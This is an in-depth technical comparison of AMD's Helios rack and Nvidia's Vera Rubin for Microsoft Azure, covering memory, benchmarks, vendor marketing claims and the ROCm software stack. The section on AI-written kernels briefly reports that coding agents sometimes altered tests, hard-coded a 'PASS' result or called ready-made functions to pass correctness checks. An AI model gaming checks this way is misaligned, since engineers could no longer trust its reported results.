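- The processors also come from AMD. They connect to the accelerators through Infinity Fabric, AMD's own technology, so a customer can choose between Venice models but probably cannot switch to an Intel processor.
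- Broadcom makes the switch chips for the scale-up network, in HPE's version as well as AMD's. Other companies' UALink switches could eventually provide an alternative.

The scale-up network uses standard Ethernet switches, but according to AMD's white paper, its links run the Infinity Fabric protocol. This also makes the network less open than its name suggests, because another company's accelerator could not simply plug into a Helios rack, even if it supported Ethernet.

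Because Helios is open, a company like Microsoft has more freedom to fit the rack to its data centers and more choice of who assembles it. This openness does little to protect Microsoft if AMD, TSMC or Broadcom cannot deliver enough chips.

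## How does Helios compare with Nvidia's rack for running AI models?

Helios has 50% more memory than Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, slightly more memory bandwidth and equally fast links within the rack. Which rack does arithmetic faster depends on which Nvidia figure one uses. AMD estimates that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar, but it modeled this figure rather than measuring it. Nvidia published test results for Vera Rubin in the autumn of 2026, but there is still no confirmed public result for a full Helios rack.

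### What limits the speed

An MI455X can do about 1,700 FP4 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. In FP4, a parameter takes about half a byte, and each token needs two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The chip therefore has to use each parameter it fetches for roughly 460 tokens before the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching.

A long prompt easily passes that point, so faster arithmetic means a shorter wait for the first word of the answer. When the accelerator writes the answer for a single user, it uses each parameter for only one token, and memory sets a simple upper limit:

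*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

The rack can serve many users with one read of the model's parameters, but it has to read each user's key-value cache separately. In long conversations, the caches take up most of the memory and reading time.

### A model with a trillion parameters

Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, according to *Architecture-Aware LLM Inference Optimization on AMD Instinct GPUs* (Georgiou, 2026). A model of that size takes up 531 gigabytes in FP4 with shared scales. When hundreds of people use it at once, their tokens go to different experts (subsets of the parameters), so the rack has to read nearly all of the parameters at each step.

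Suppose each user has a 128,000-token conversation with a 43-gigabyte cache, as in Llama 3 70B. If the operator fills the rack with such conversations, the rack reads its whole memory once at every step.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the rack | 31,104 GB | 20,736 GB |
| Left for caches | 30,573 GB | 20,205 GB |
| Conversations that fit | 711 | 469 |
| Time to read the whole memory | 18.5 ms | 13.1 ms |
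| Upper limit per user | 54 tokens/s | 76 tokens/s |
| Upper limit for the rack | 38,300 tokens/s | 35,800 tokens/s |

Helios can hold about 50% more conversations than Nvidia's rack but produces only 7% more tokens. Its memory is much larger but only slightly faster, so serving the extra users slows responses for everyone. These figures are upper limits that real racks don't reach, because accelerators also have to exchange results. Newer models often store a more compact cache, which would let both racks hold more conversations.

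The extra memory is more useful when the rack stores a lot of data that it doesn't have to read for every token. Some newer models, such as DeepSeek V4, read only part of the cache for each token. AI agents also pause while they wait for a program to finish or a person to reply. If the rack can keep a paused agent's cache in memory, it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation when the agent resumes.

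Those caches can get large during long tasks. Nvidia (2026) describes 230 coding and office tasks from a new benchmark in which the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the agent's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th. At Llama 3 70B's rate, the cache would grow from 10 gigabytes to 67.

Memory also matters more when an operator runs a model on only a few accelerators. After loading the trillion-parameter model, four MI455Xs would have 1,197 gigabytes left, and four of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs would have 621. Helios's advantage in memory for conversations therefore rises from 50% to 93%. This could help Microsoft run models with too few users to fill a rack.

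Some Helios racks will have less memory than this. In November 2026, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reported on the MI450X, a lower-memory version of the accelerator. AMD presumably expects some customers to prefer a cheaper chip, given the price of HBM. The Azure VM series is named after the MI455X, so Microsoft seems to have chosen the version with more memory.

### The two racks on paper

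The figures below are theoretical peaks. Most come from StorageReview, with per-accelerator figures multiplied by 72 to give rack totals. The higher FP4 figure for Nvidia comes from xpu.pub's *Ain’t Too Proud*.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic, Nvidia's dense figure | 2.90 exaflops | 2.52 exaflops | 15% more |
| FP4 arithmetic, Nvidia's higher figure | 2.90 exaflops | 3.60 exaflops | 19% less |
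| FP8 arithmetic | 1.45 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops | 15% more |
| Memory | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | 50% more |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.68 PB/s | 1.58 PB/s | 6% more |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s | Equal |
| Scale-out bandwidth, both directions | 43 TB/s | 29 TB/s | 50% more |

Matching Nvidia's scale-up bandwidth may be AMD's biggest advance. Nvidia's rack-scale network had been faster than anything AMD offered for two generations, and StorageReview considers that network essential for getting the best speed from mixture-of-experts models.

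Nvidia's rack has 36 switch chips in nine trays, while AMD's has 12 chips in six. If a switch tray fails, each Nvidia GPU loses about a ninth of its bandwidth, and each AMD accelerator loses a sixth. AMD argues that using fewer, larger switches leaves fewer parts in the rack that can break.

Nvidia's rack has a much faster connection between CPU and GPU. Each of its Vera CPUs has a 1.8-terabyte-per-second link that two GPUs share, while each MI455X in Helios has its own 256-gigabyte-per-second link, counting both directions. The difference affects inference when an operator moves caches to server memory to free up HBM. Bringing back a 43-gigabyte cache would take about a third of a second in Helios. In Nvidia's rack it would take about a tenth of a second, if the two GPUs share the link equally and Nvidia's figure also counts both directions.

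The two racks seem to need similar amounts of power. Nvidia listed 101 kilowatts for a group of 32 Rubin GPUs in a November benchmark, which would be 227 kilowatts for 72 GPUs. Helios draws 225 to 245 kilowatts. Nvidia's rack is half as wide, so it fits more computing into the same floor area, but this helps little in a data center that runs out of power before space.

### Why both companies can claim the lead in FP4

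AMD rates the MI455X at 40.26 petaflops in FP4. In its launch material, AMD says this is 15% more than Nvidia's rack offers. According to a footnote, the comparison uses Nvidia's "dense" figure, which is 35 petaflops per GPU. xpu.pub lists the Rubin GPU at 50 petaflops, which would put Nvidia 24% ahead.

A dense figure measures the chip's speed when it carries out every multiplication. The higher figure presumably assumes that the chip can skip some of them. One way to do this is structured sparsity, which sets two of every four values to zero so the hardware can skip the multiplications that involve them. The MI455X also supports this, according to xpu.pub. How much a chip can skip without spoiling the answers depends on the model, so the dense figure is safer for a general comparison. A customer whose model runs well on Nvidia's faster setting would still have good reason to use the higher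 figure.

Mixing the two figures produces odd results. Amir (2026), in *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute*, puts AMD ahead on compute only per GPU, not per rack. Both racks have 72 GPUs, so a lead per GPU must also be a lead per rack, unless the two comparisons use different figures for Nvidia.

The companies also use different versions of FP4. AMD follows an open standard in which each block of 32 numbers shares a multiplier that must be a power of two. Nvidia's version uses blocks of 16 numbers, and the multiplier can be a fraction. This makes Nvidia's format more precise, but it uses about a quarter of a bit more per number. The MI455X also supports smaller blocks and fractional multipliers. AMD measured 20 petaflops, half the theoretical peak, but did not say which version it used. StorageReview concludes that the only fair comparison is tokens per second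 at equal accuracy.

The 15% difference on paper is also small compared with the gap between AMD's peak figure and the speed AMD measured. If Nvidia's software reached 60% of its GPU's dense peak and AMD's stayed at 50%, the Rubin GPU would be slightly faster.

### "Up to 30% more tokens per dollar"

AMD made this claim in the second line of its launch highlights and put the details in the footnotes. It estimated how many tokens each rack would produce with Kimi K2 Thinking, a close relative of the trillion-parameter model in the example above. Each request had 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. AMD then combined its estimates for slow, medium and fast service to each user and divided the result by a "pricing projection" for an hour of GPU time.

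Another footnote describes the throughput figures as modeling, although StorageReview refers to "internal tests". AMD modeled Helios and compared it with Nvidia's published results from modeling Vera Rubin. Relying on modeling was hard to avoid in July, when AMD had not yet shipped a rack.

StorageReview also reports that AMD expects 10–15% more tokens per second from each GPU on this model. That accounts for at most half of the 30%, so for both claims to hold, an hour on an MI455X would have to cost about 12–15% less than an hour on a Rubin GPU. This estimate is rough because AMD's "up to 30%" might apply to conditions where its speed advantage is greater.

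The table shows how much the result depends on price.

| Hourly price of an MI455X compared with a Rubin GPU | Tokens per dollar if AMD is 10% faster | Tokens per dollar if AMD is 15% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15% lower | 29% more | 35% more |
| Equal | 10% more | 15% more |
| 10% higher | Equal | 5% more |
| 20% higher | 8% fewer | 4% fewer |

AMD does not give the prices it assumed, and outsiders do not have firm ones either. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives a price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, the same range as Forkast's estimate. The top of that range is 10% above the bottom, so the uncertainty in the price of Helios alone is about as large as the speed advantage AMD expects. Large customers also negotiate discounts, and AMD has given some of them rights to its shares, which lowers their effective cost.

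The workload doesn't look especially favorable to AMD. Its conversations are 40,000 tokens long, much shorter than those of many AI agents, and longer ones would make more use of Helios's memory. But the model was already dated, since by November the industry was testing racks with Kimi K3, which is almost three times as large.

AMD's estimate of a 10–15% lead is plausible and roughly fits the specifications, since Helios has more memory, more bandwidth and, by the dense figure, faster arithmetic. Whether a customer gets 30% more for its money depends on the price, which AMD has not published.

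### "34 times" the previous accelerator

AMD also said that the MI455X delivers "34x higher token throughput" than the MI355X. The hardware improved by much less, with four times the FP4 speed, 2.9 times the memory bandwidth and about 3.3 times the scale-up bandwidth.

According to the footnote, AMD combined measurements and calculations for DeepSeek V4 Flash in FP4 at several levels of "interactivity", the number of tokens each user receives per second. xpu.pub gives the full range as 4 to 34 times, with the largest gains at the highest speeds per user. AMD's press release gives only the top of the range, without the words "up to".

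The gain grows with interactivity because the old system approaches its maximum speed. Suppose a server of eight MI355Xs can deliver at most 100 tokens per second to one user. An operator can share it among many users at 40 tokens per second each, but among very few at 95. A much faster rack can still serve many users at 95. The ratio between the two systems therefore becomes very large near the old system's limit, and is meaningless beyond it. The 34-fold gain applies to a service that the MI355X could barely provide. For a slower service, the gain should be closer to fourfold.

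xpu.pub also reports that the MI455X cuts the cost of a token by up to 18 times. If that applies at the same point as the 34, AMD is assuming that an hour on the new chip costs almost twice as much as an hour on the old one.

Comparisons with the MI355X also depend on the date, because its software kept improving. In June 2026, AMD (2026) reported that in less than a month, engineers had made DeepSeek V4 Pro run more than 100 times as fast on the same chip, so the first version was evidently very slow. AMD dates its comparison to July, after that work, which makes the figure of 34 more credible than it would have been in May. But the launch footnote doesn't specify the software, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test.

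### Why the old AMD servers fell behind

Results from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' open-source benchmark, suggest how much AMD could gain from a rack. In March 2026, AMD's MI355X GPU, in an ordinary server, reached 2,687 tokens per second per GPU on Kimi K2.5, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*. Nvidia's B200 GPU, also in an ordinary server, reached 4,021. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack was 4.7 to 5.3 times as fast per GPU as the MI355X.

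The B200 server and the GB200 rack use the same generation of Nvidia GPU. Nvidia was about 1.5 times as fast as AMD in servers and about five times as fast in a rack, so most of the larger gap came from the rack and the software written for it. SemiAnalysis notes that most of the MI355X tests were limited to four or eight GPUs, so they could not spread a model's experts over a large group. Those tests also did not use separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers.

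Helios removes the first of these limits because 72 of its accelerators share a scale-up network. The second depends on software. AMD's speed on this model rose 7.7-fold in the 25 days before that result, mostly through software changes, so early Helios scores could also become outdated quickly.

SemiAnalysis added that the MI355X sometimes cost less per token because cloud providers charged less to rent it. The comparison that matters to Microsoft is between Helios and Vera Rubin, but InferenceX does not appear to have a published result for the MI455X yet.

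### MLPerf in September

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks run by MLCommons, an industry group whose members include AMD and Nvidia. Companies test their own machines under common rules, and MLCommons reviews the results. In the "offline" scenario, all requests are available from the start and the system can process them in any order. In the "server" scenario, requests arrive at irregular intervals and the system has to answer within a time limit.

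In the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, Nvidia reached 2,494,310 tokens per second offline and 1,555,110 in the server scenario with the model DeepSeek-R1. The system had 288 GPUs in four GB300 racks, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*. Each GPU therefore averaged about 8,661 tokens per second offline and 5,400 in the server scenario.

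The next round, MLPerf Inference v6.1, came out on 16 September and was the first to include Vera Rubin, according to Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). A cluster of 512 MI355Xs took first place with DeepSeek-R1 in both scenarios, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's largest entries had 288 GPUs, so AMD's cluster could have won even if each chip had been only 57% as fast as Nvidia's. The result still shows that AMD can keep hundreds of accelerators busy on one large model, which it will also have to do with Helios.

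HardverFokusz.hu reports mixed results on other models. Nvidia's GB300 led on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b among systems with eight and 72 GPUs, while AMD beat the GB200 on the older Llama 2 70B. Nvidia had raised some of its scores by up to 1.6 times since April through software alone. Nvidia's system of 72 Rubin GPUs was 95% faster than the GB300.

These results don't rank the two companies' chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) noted that in the April round the chipmakers used different models, scenarios and system sizes, and that each presented its figures to suit its own strengths. The same caution applies to the September round.

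It is unclear whether the MI455X took part. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* (2026) mentions "a new GPU with validated performance", which could be the MI455X or the MI350P, a smaller accelerator for ordinary servers that AMD launched on the same day. *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) gives a November 2026 score for the MI455X of 21,333 tokens per second per GPU with DeepSeek-R1 in the offline scenario. That would be about 2.5 times the GB300's April score, which is believable for the hardware, but the date does not fit because the offline scenario belongs to the round published in September. Without confirmation from AMD or MLCommons, the figure is not good evidence.

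### A test with AI agents

MLCommons published the first full version of another benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, in November. The test sends requests to a model over a network, as a customer's program would, and simulates agents that write code or handle office tasks. It also checks output quality, so a company cannot gain speed by compressing a model until it makes mistakes.

Nvidia submitted results for Vera Rubin and the GB300 running Kimi K3. The table shows the results Nvidia chose to compare, in which users received at least 50 tokens per second on average.

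| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests in progress at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time within which 90% of answers began | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Status | Provisional | Verified |

Nvidia advertises this as more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt. Per GPU, the difference is 28 times. Yet a Rubin GPU has only 2.75 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300 GPU and 2.3 times its dense FP4 speed. It was about twice as fast in September's MLPerf round and up to twice as fast in November's training tests, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026).

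The explanation is probably the same as for AMD's 34. At 50 tokens per second per user, the GB300 system was handling just one request per GPU, so Nvidia was comparing a new system running well within its limits with an old one close to its limit. Differences in software and settings may also explain some of the gap.

The Vera Rubin result is the useful one for a buyer, with 32 GPUs serving 1,024 requests on one of the largest open models at a speed that suits interactive work. MLCommons had not verified the result when Nvidia published it, so it may change.

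Helios could also do well in this test. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. With the model loaded, 32 Rubin GPUs have about 7.5 gigabytes of memory left for each of the 1,024 requests, while 32 MI455Xs would have 12. Helios could use the extra memory to serve more agents or keep longer conversations. Whether it would also produce more tokens depends mostly on bandwidth and software, where its advantage is small or unproven.

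AMD helped develop the benchmark and has said it looks forward to publishing results for its Instinct accelerators. It does not seem to have published any for Helios yet.

### What nobody has tested yet

No public test has run the same model on Helios and Vera Rubin under the same conditions. AMD's launch measurements covered separate parts of the system, such as memory bandwidth and the scale-up network. The results were fairly close to specification, except in FP4 arithmetic, but a rack with fast parts can still serve a large model slowly if the software coordinates them badly. There are also no public figures for how many tokens Helios produces per kilowatt or how often failures interrupt its work over several months.

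No one has published a test of Helios inside Azure either. Microsoft may change AMD's design, and virtual machines and Azure's network can also affect speed. Microsoft showed that customers using its Nvidia-based ND GB300 v6 series get nearly the same performance as in a standard benchmark, but it has released nothing similar for ND MI455X v7.

Outsiders may be able to make the comparison without waiting for Microsoft. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes the scope of MLPerf Endpoints as "If it has an API, we can measure it" (an API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another). Once Microsoft opens the new series to customers, a customer could install Kimi K3 on it and on an Nvidia machine in Azure, then run the same test on both. That customer would also know each machine's hourly price, and could calculate tokens per dollar without AMD's projected prices.

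## Can software written for Nvidia chips run well on AMD's?

Most software written for Nvidia chips runs on AMD's, but its speed varies widely. A model written in a common framework usually needs no changes. Its speed depends on software closer to the chip, which Nvidia has been developing for much longer. AMD has closed much of the gap since 2024, but when it launched Helios in July 2026, the public software for spreading one model across a whole rack was unfinished.

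### The layers between a model and a chip

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. ROCm is AMD's counterpart, and its programming language, HIP, closely resembles CUDA. Several layers of software connect a model to the chip, and only some differ between the two companies.

| Layer | What it does | On Nvidia | On AMD | What a customer has to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Lets developers describe a model in Python | PyTorch | PyTorch | Usually nothing |
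| Serving engine | Groups users' requests and manages their caches | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM, SGLang | The installed version and some settings |
| Kernels | Small programs that do the calculations on the chip | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton | Any kernels written in CUDA |
| Communication library | Moves data between accelerators | NCCL | RCCL | Usually nothing, since RCCL is an adaptation of NCCL |
| Driver | Loads kernels and manages the chip's memory | Nvidia's | AMD's | Nothing in the code |

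TensorWave's *Easy Porting* explains that with PyTorch's ROCm version, a script that requests a device called "cuda" gets an AMD GPU, so the script can stay as it is.

According to AMD (2026), developers look for an open-source ROCm equivalent when a program relies on a library that only supports Nvidia, and they convert any custom CUDA kernels to HIP one at a time.

AMD's hipify tool can translate CUDA code automatically, but the result may not compile or may run slowly. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AMD, explains that the translated code keeps choices that suit an Nvidia chip, such as how to divide a matrix into blocks. The code may also be written for a chip that processes calculations in groups of 32, as Nvidia's do, whereas AMD's earlier accelerators used groups of 64.

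The MI455X also uses groups of 32, which removes one obstacle to running Nvidia code but creates one for AMD's existing code. According to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), the chip's instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's. AMD therefore has to rewrite and retest many kernels. Microsoft's experience with the MI300X will help with the upper layers of the software, but kernels tuned for that chip will need new work.

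### Following one request

Suppose a user sends a question to a large model that runs on several accelerators.

1. The serving engine adds the question to a batch of other users' requests and sets aside memory for its key-value cache.
2. PyTorch goes through the model layer by layer and chooses kernels for each calculation.
3. The accelerators run those kernels. Some multiply matrices, and others handle attention, the step that relates tokens to one another.
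4. The communication library combines the accelerators' results. This is a collective operation, so every accelerator waits for the slowest one.
5. After the last layer, the engine picks a token, sends it to the user and starts again at step 2.

A mistake in step 2 can slow the model down even when a good kernel exists. PyTorch has two common functions for multiplying matrices, `torch.matmul` and `F.Linear`, which should be equally fast. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, found that `F.Linear` was much slower on AMD's chips because it still used the older and slower of AMD's two libraries of matrix kernels. AMD fixed the problem after they reported it.

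In step 3, how much a poor kernel slows the system depends on how often the model uses it. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators in Alibaba's data centers, where one attention operation accounted for 36% of GPU time. If that operation's kernel ran at half speed, the system would produce about 27% fewer tokens. Halving the speed of a kernel that takes 2.5% of the time would reduce output by only about 2%.

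Delays in step 4 add up because they recur in every layer. If a model takes 5 milliseconds to generate each token and makes 200 exchanges per token, an extra 10 microseconds per exchange would slow the user's output from 200 tokens per second to 143.

A faulty kernel can also make a model's answers wrong, which a speed test would not detect. Shan and colleagues describe a fault in AITER, AMD's library of tuned kernels, that made DeepSeek-R1 write fluent but incorrect answers and score zero on a mathematics test. AMD fixed it in June 2026. A smaller fault remained in July that reduced accuracy from about 94% to 80% when the system handled 64 requests at once, and AMD declined to prioritize a fix.

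### From "0%" to "a great chance"

SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the InferenceX benchmark, has published the most detailed criticism of ROCm. In December 2024, after five months of testing, Patel and colleagues at the firm reported that bugs made it impossible to train models on the MI300X with AMD's standard software. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, the chip reached about 620 trillion operations per second, less than half its advertised 1,307 trillion. Nvidia's H100 reached about 720 trillion of an advertised 989 trillion. AMD's result also required a special version of the software built by one of its senior engineers. SemiAnalysis later said that at the time it had given AMD a 0% chance of catching up.

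AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, contacted the firm within hours. On a call the next day, she acknowledged many of the gaps and questioned both teams about them for an hour and a half, according to *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025). By April 2025, AMD had added MI300-series accelerators to PyTorch's automated tests, which had previously included no MI300Xs.

Patel and colleagues called this rapid progress and raised their estimate of AMD's chances. But they also found that RCCL was falling further behind Nvidia's NCCL, and that AMD's engineers had less than a twentieth as many GPUs to work with as Nvidia's. New techniques still reached CUDA first. For example, FlashAttention, a much faster way to calculate attention, came with CUDA code, and AMD needed several quarters to produce its own optimized version.

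In July 2026, Shan and colleagues gave AMD "a great chance of success" if it could overcome two risks: the difficulty of manufacturing Helios and a shortage of stable GPU clusters for writing and testing software. The team responsible for vLLM had been working towards 90% of Nvidia's coverage in the tests that stop faulty changes from entering the code, but that work went backwards after AMD moved some of the team's machines elsewhere. AMD also missed its July target for nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang on the MI455X, and the new target was October.

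For Helios, the most important gap was in the software for mixture-of-experts models. Shan and colleagues found no public software that could spread a model's experts widely across MI455Xs, though doing so is one of the main reasons to connect 72 of them. PyTorch's code for the chip was not automatically tested on the chip, and some important functions produced errors.

AMD said the same week that PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang were "already enabled on MI455X and seeing great results". Both accounts can be true, because a framework can run on a new chip long before it can use 72 of them efficiently. Anyone can check the public code that SemiAnalysis examined, but its account of AMD's internal clusters relies on what AMD's engineers told it. AMD may also have newer software that it shares only with large customers such as Microsoft.

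AMD released ROCm 10.0 in August. AMD's *ROCm 10.0* describes the company's communication libraries as the largest investment in the release. One of them, RCCL, now lets GPUs start network transfers without involving the CPU. AMD also now builds and checks all the parts of ROCm together. Digital Citizen's *AMD ROCm 10 Brings 3.3x Higher Inference Performance* reports AMD's claim that systems using its new tools run inference 3.3 times as fast on average as with ROCm 7. This internal comparison with AMD's older software does not show how much of the gap with Nvidia remains.

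### Writing kernels once for both chips

Triton, a programming language from OpenAI, reduces the need for separate CUDA and HIP kernels. A developer writes a kernel in a form of Python, and Triton's compiler produces machine code for either company's chips. The same kernel can still be slow on one company's chips because the best block sizes and memory layouts differ.

OpenAI and AMD are using Triton and ROCm to optimize GPT-type models for Helios, which could help Microsoft directly. Shan and colleagues believe OpenAI will be the main user of Azure's Helios racks, although neither Microsoft nor AMD said so when they announced the deal. If OpenAI is the main user, engineers who know both the models and Triton well will do much of the tuning.

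Developers will also have less work to do on model files. Many publish models in Nvidia's own 4-bit format, which the MI455X can process directly, unlike the MI355X.

### Can AI write the missing kernels?

AMD is relying heavily on AI to speed up this work. Its ROCm.ai tools, launched in July 2026, give instructions for AMD's hardware to coding assistants such as Claude and Codex. AMD's *ROCm.AI* includes the sample request "Serve Qwen 3.6 27B on my AMD Instinct GPU."

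A component called Hyperloom runs a model, finds the slowest steps, has AI agents rewrite the kernels, and checks each new version for correctness and speed. According to AMD's *Hyperloom*, this saves weeks of engineering per model. In August, AMD listed the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X as supported, but not the MI455X.

Anthropic and AMD have also agreed to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to optimize programs for AMD's accelerators and to help develop ROCm. Shan and colleagues report that Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, said he had used Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software working on AMD hardware. His account suggests that a first port can now be quick, but it does not show how fast the ported software ran.

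Published tests show that AI models of 2025 and early 2026 still often failed to write correct code for AMD chips. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues gave models 200 PyTorch calculations to rewrite as HIP kernels, with one attempt at each. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote code that compiled in 75.5% of cases but gave correct results in only 24%. A much smaller model that AMD trained on examples of working kernels got 34% right. GPT-5 did better at improving existing HIP kernels, succeeding in 87% of cases.

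Yang and colleagues tested newer agents on 30 operations from Alibaba's services. They disguised the accelerator's name, but it appears to have been an AMD chip, judging by the software. The best agent, GPT-5.5, averaged 10.7% of the hardware's theoretical maximum speed, with slower operations counting for more in the average. The task was unusually hard because the agents had to use FlyDSL, an AMD kernel language that barely appeared in their training data. Some agents passed the correctness tests by calling ready-made functions instead of writing the kernel.

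The results improved when Yang and colleagues gave two of the agents reference kernels, notes on the hardware and measurements of each attempt. On three operations, the new kernels ran 1.06 to 1.31 times as fast as the ones Alibaba had been using. These results are promising but narrow, because the researchers timed each kernel only once, on one input size.

AI can also improve kernels that engineers have already tuned. *AsmEvo* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to edit the machine code of finished kernels on the MI300X. On average, kernels from AITER became 1.09 times as fast, and Triton kernels from vLLM and SGLang became 1.18 times as fast. The effect on a whole model is smaller. If a kernel takes 36% of the model's running time, making it 1.18 times as fast raises total output by about 6%.

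Larger gains are possible where the original kernel is weak. Shan and colleagues report that one rewrite by GEAK, the agent that writes kernels for Hyperloom, made a model on the MI355X 21.8% faster overall. AMD had to add safeguards because agents sometimes changed the tests or hard-coded a "PASS" result.

Nvidia can use AI agents too, but AMD probably has more to gain because it has fewer engineers and more untuned kernels. Much of ROCm is also open source, so agents can read and change it. But agents need GPUs to test their work, and AMD is short of them.

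### Microsoft's own conversion tools

An unnamed Microsoft employee quoted by Wccftech said the company has built "toolkits to help convert like CUDA models to ROCm" for the MI300X, but did not explain how they work. Wccftech guesses that they translate CUDA calls while a program is running, as the independent tool ZLUDA does. ZLUDA was still in development when Wccftech's *This Tool Claims to Run the De-Facto CUDA Code on Non-NVIDIA GPUs* described it. One anonymous remark is thin evidence, and it doesn't cover how fast the converted models run.

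A better-documented tool is ONNX Runtime, open-source software from Microsoft that runs models on many kinds of hardware. Microsoft added support for AMD's Instinct accelerators through a ROCm component in version 1.8.1. That component has since reached the end of its life, and according to ONNX Runtime's documentation page *AMD*, users should switch to MIGraphX, another AMD component, from ROCm 7.1 onwards. Portable software therefore still needs maintenance when the layers beneath it change.

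### Why Microsoft needs less than its customers do

A company that serves a few large models can concentrate on a small number of kernels. In Alibaba's data, five operations took about 64% of GPU time and ten took about 80%. Microsoft can tune the most-used kernels for its chosen models, settle on software versions that work together, and ignore the parts of ROCm it doesn't use.

It can also spread the cost over many machines. A 5% speedup across 10,000 accelerators is equivalent to adding 500 more, and the value of those 500 could pay for a team of engineers. The same speedup gives a customer with eight accelerators the equivalent of less than half of one.

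With this approach, Microsoft has to repeat some of the work, because each new model may need different kernels. Patel and colleagues observed in 2024 that AMD's customers tended to rely on hand-written inference kernels, which performed poorly outside a narrow range of uses. Microsoft also needs the software that spreads very large models across a rack, which was the least finished part in July. Shan and colleagues say that poor software and unreliable memory chips led Microsoft to skip the two accelerators after the MI300X. Microsoft's return to AMD suggests that it now expects the software to be good enough, at least for the models it plans to run.

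If a model runs badly on Helios, Microsoft can also keep it on its own Maia chips or Nvidia's while engineers improve the AMD version.

Customers who rent ND MI455X v7 machines will have to deal with more of these problems themselves. Those who run a popular open model in vLLM or SGLang should have the least trouble, especially if AMD has already tuned that model. They should still compare the model's answers on AMD and Nvidia machines, with as many simultaneous users as they expect. A standard PyTorch model will probably run too, but one slow or missing function could cancel out any savings from a lower rental price.

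Moving to AMD is hardest for a company with many CUDA kernels of its own. AI agents can make the first conversion much cheaper, but the company still has to check the results and tune the kernels for the MI455X. If it also rents Nvidia machines, it has to maintain two versions. This work may be worthwhile for a service that will run on hundreds of accelerators for years, but probably not for a short project on a few.

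## What do the AMD processors and network chips in the deal do?

The processors handle AI work that doesn't suit accelerators, such as cleaning training data and running the programs that AI agents write. The network chips direct traffic between machines so the processors don't have to. Much of this hardware can also work alongside Nvidia's accelerators or Microsoft's own, so its value to Microsoft doesn't depend on how well Helios performs.

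### Why AI needs so many ordinary processors

A lot of the software around a model makes small decisions that depend on earlier ones, and CPUs are better at that than accelerators.

Before a model is trained, CPUs collect, clean, filter and format the text, as Microsoft's *Accelerating AI Data Processing, HPC, and Agentic Workloads with Azure HDv2* (2026) explains. Once the model is in use, CPUs search for the documents or web pages it needs and run agents' tools. When an agent writes a program and tests it, the program runs in a sandbox, an isolated space on a CPU where a mistake cannot damage anything else.

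Reinforcement learning needs many sandboxes, because the model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Suppose one round produces 5,000 attempts at coding tasks, and testing each one takes a CPU core two minutes. A machine with 500 cores would finish in 20 minutes, and ten such machines would finish in two. If the accelerators can't continue without the results, they sit idle until testing finishes. Futurum's *Azure's AMD Partnership Expands* notes that this was the second time in six months that Microsoft had justified new hardware with reinforcement learning, after Maia 200.

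AMD says the ratio of CPUs to GPUs in AI data centers has risen from one-to-four to one-to-one, according to ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*. Helios is still at one-to-four, with 18 CPUs for 72 accelerators. Reaching one-to-one would take another 54 CPUs in separate servers. At AMD's list price of $14,904 for its largest processor, those would cost about $805,000 before memory and other parts, or roughly 15% of Forkast's estimated price for a Helios rack. AMD sells both kinds of chip and would benefit from the higher ratio, but Microsoft's description of the work also points to a growing need for CPUs.

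### Venice

Venice is a family of processors that share a design called Zen 6. According to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, the densest version has 256 cores and draws up to 600 watts. Each core can run two streams of instructions (threads) at once. Another version has 96 larger cores that reach 5 gigahertz. TSMC makes the cores on its 2-nanometer process. In May, AMD (2026) said Venice was the first high-performance computing product to ramp up production on that process.

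A Venice processor can read up to 1.6 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 614 gigabytes per second for its predecessor, Turin. Venice has more cores than Turin, which had up to 192, but bandwidth per core still roughly doubles. Venice's total memory bandwidth is about a fourteenth of that of one MI455X accelerator.

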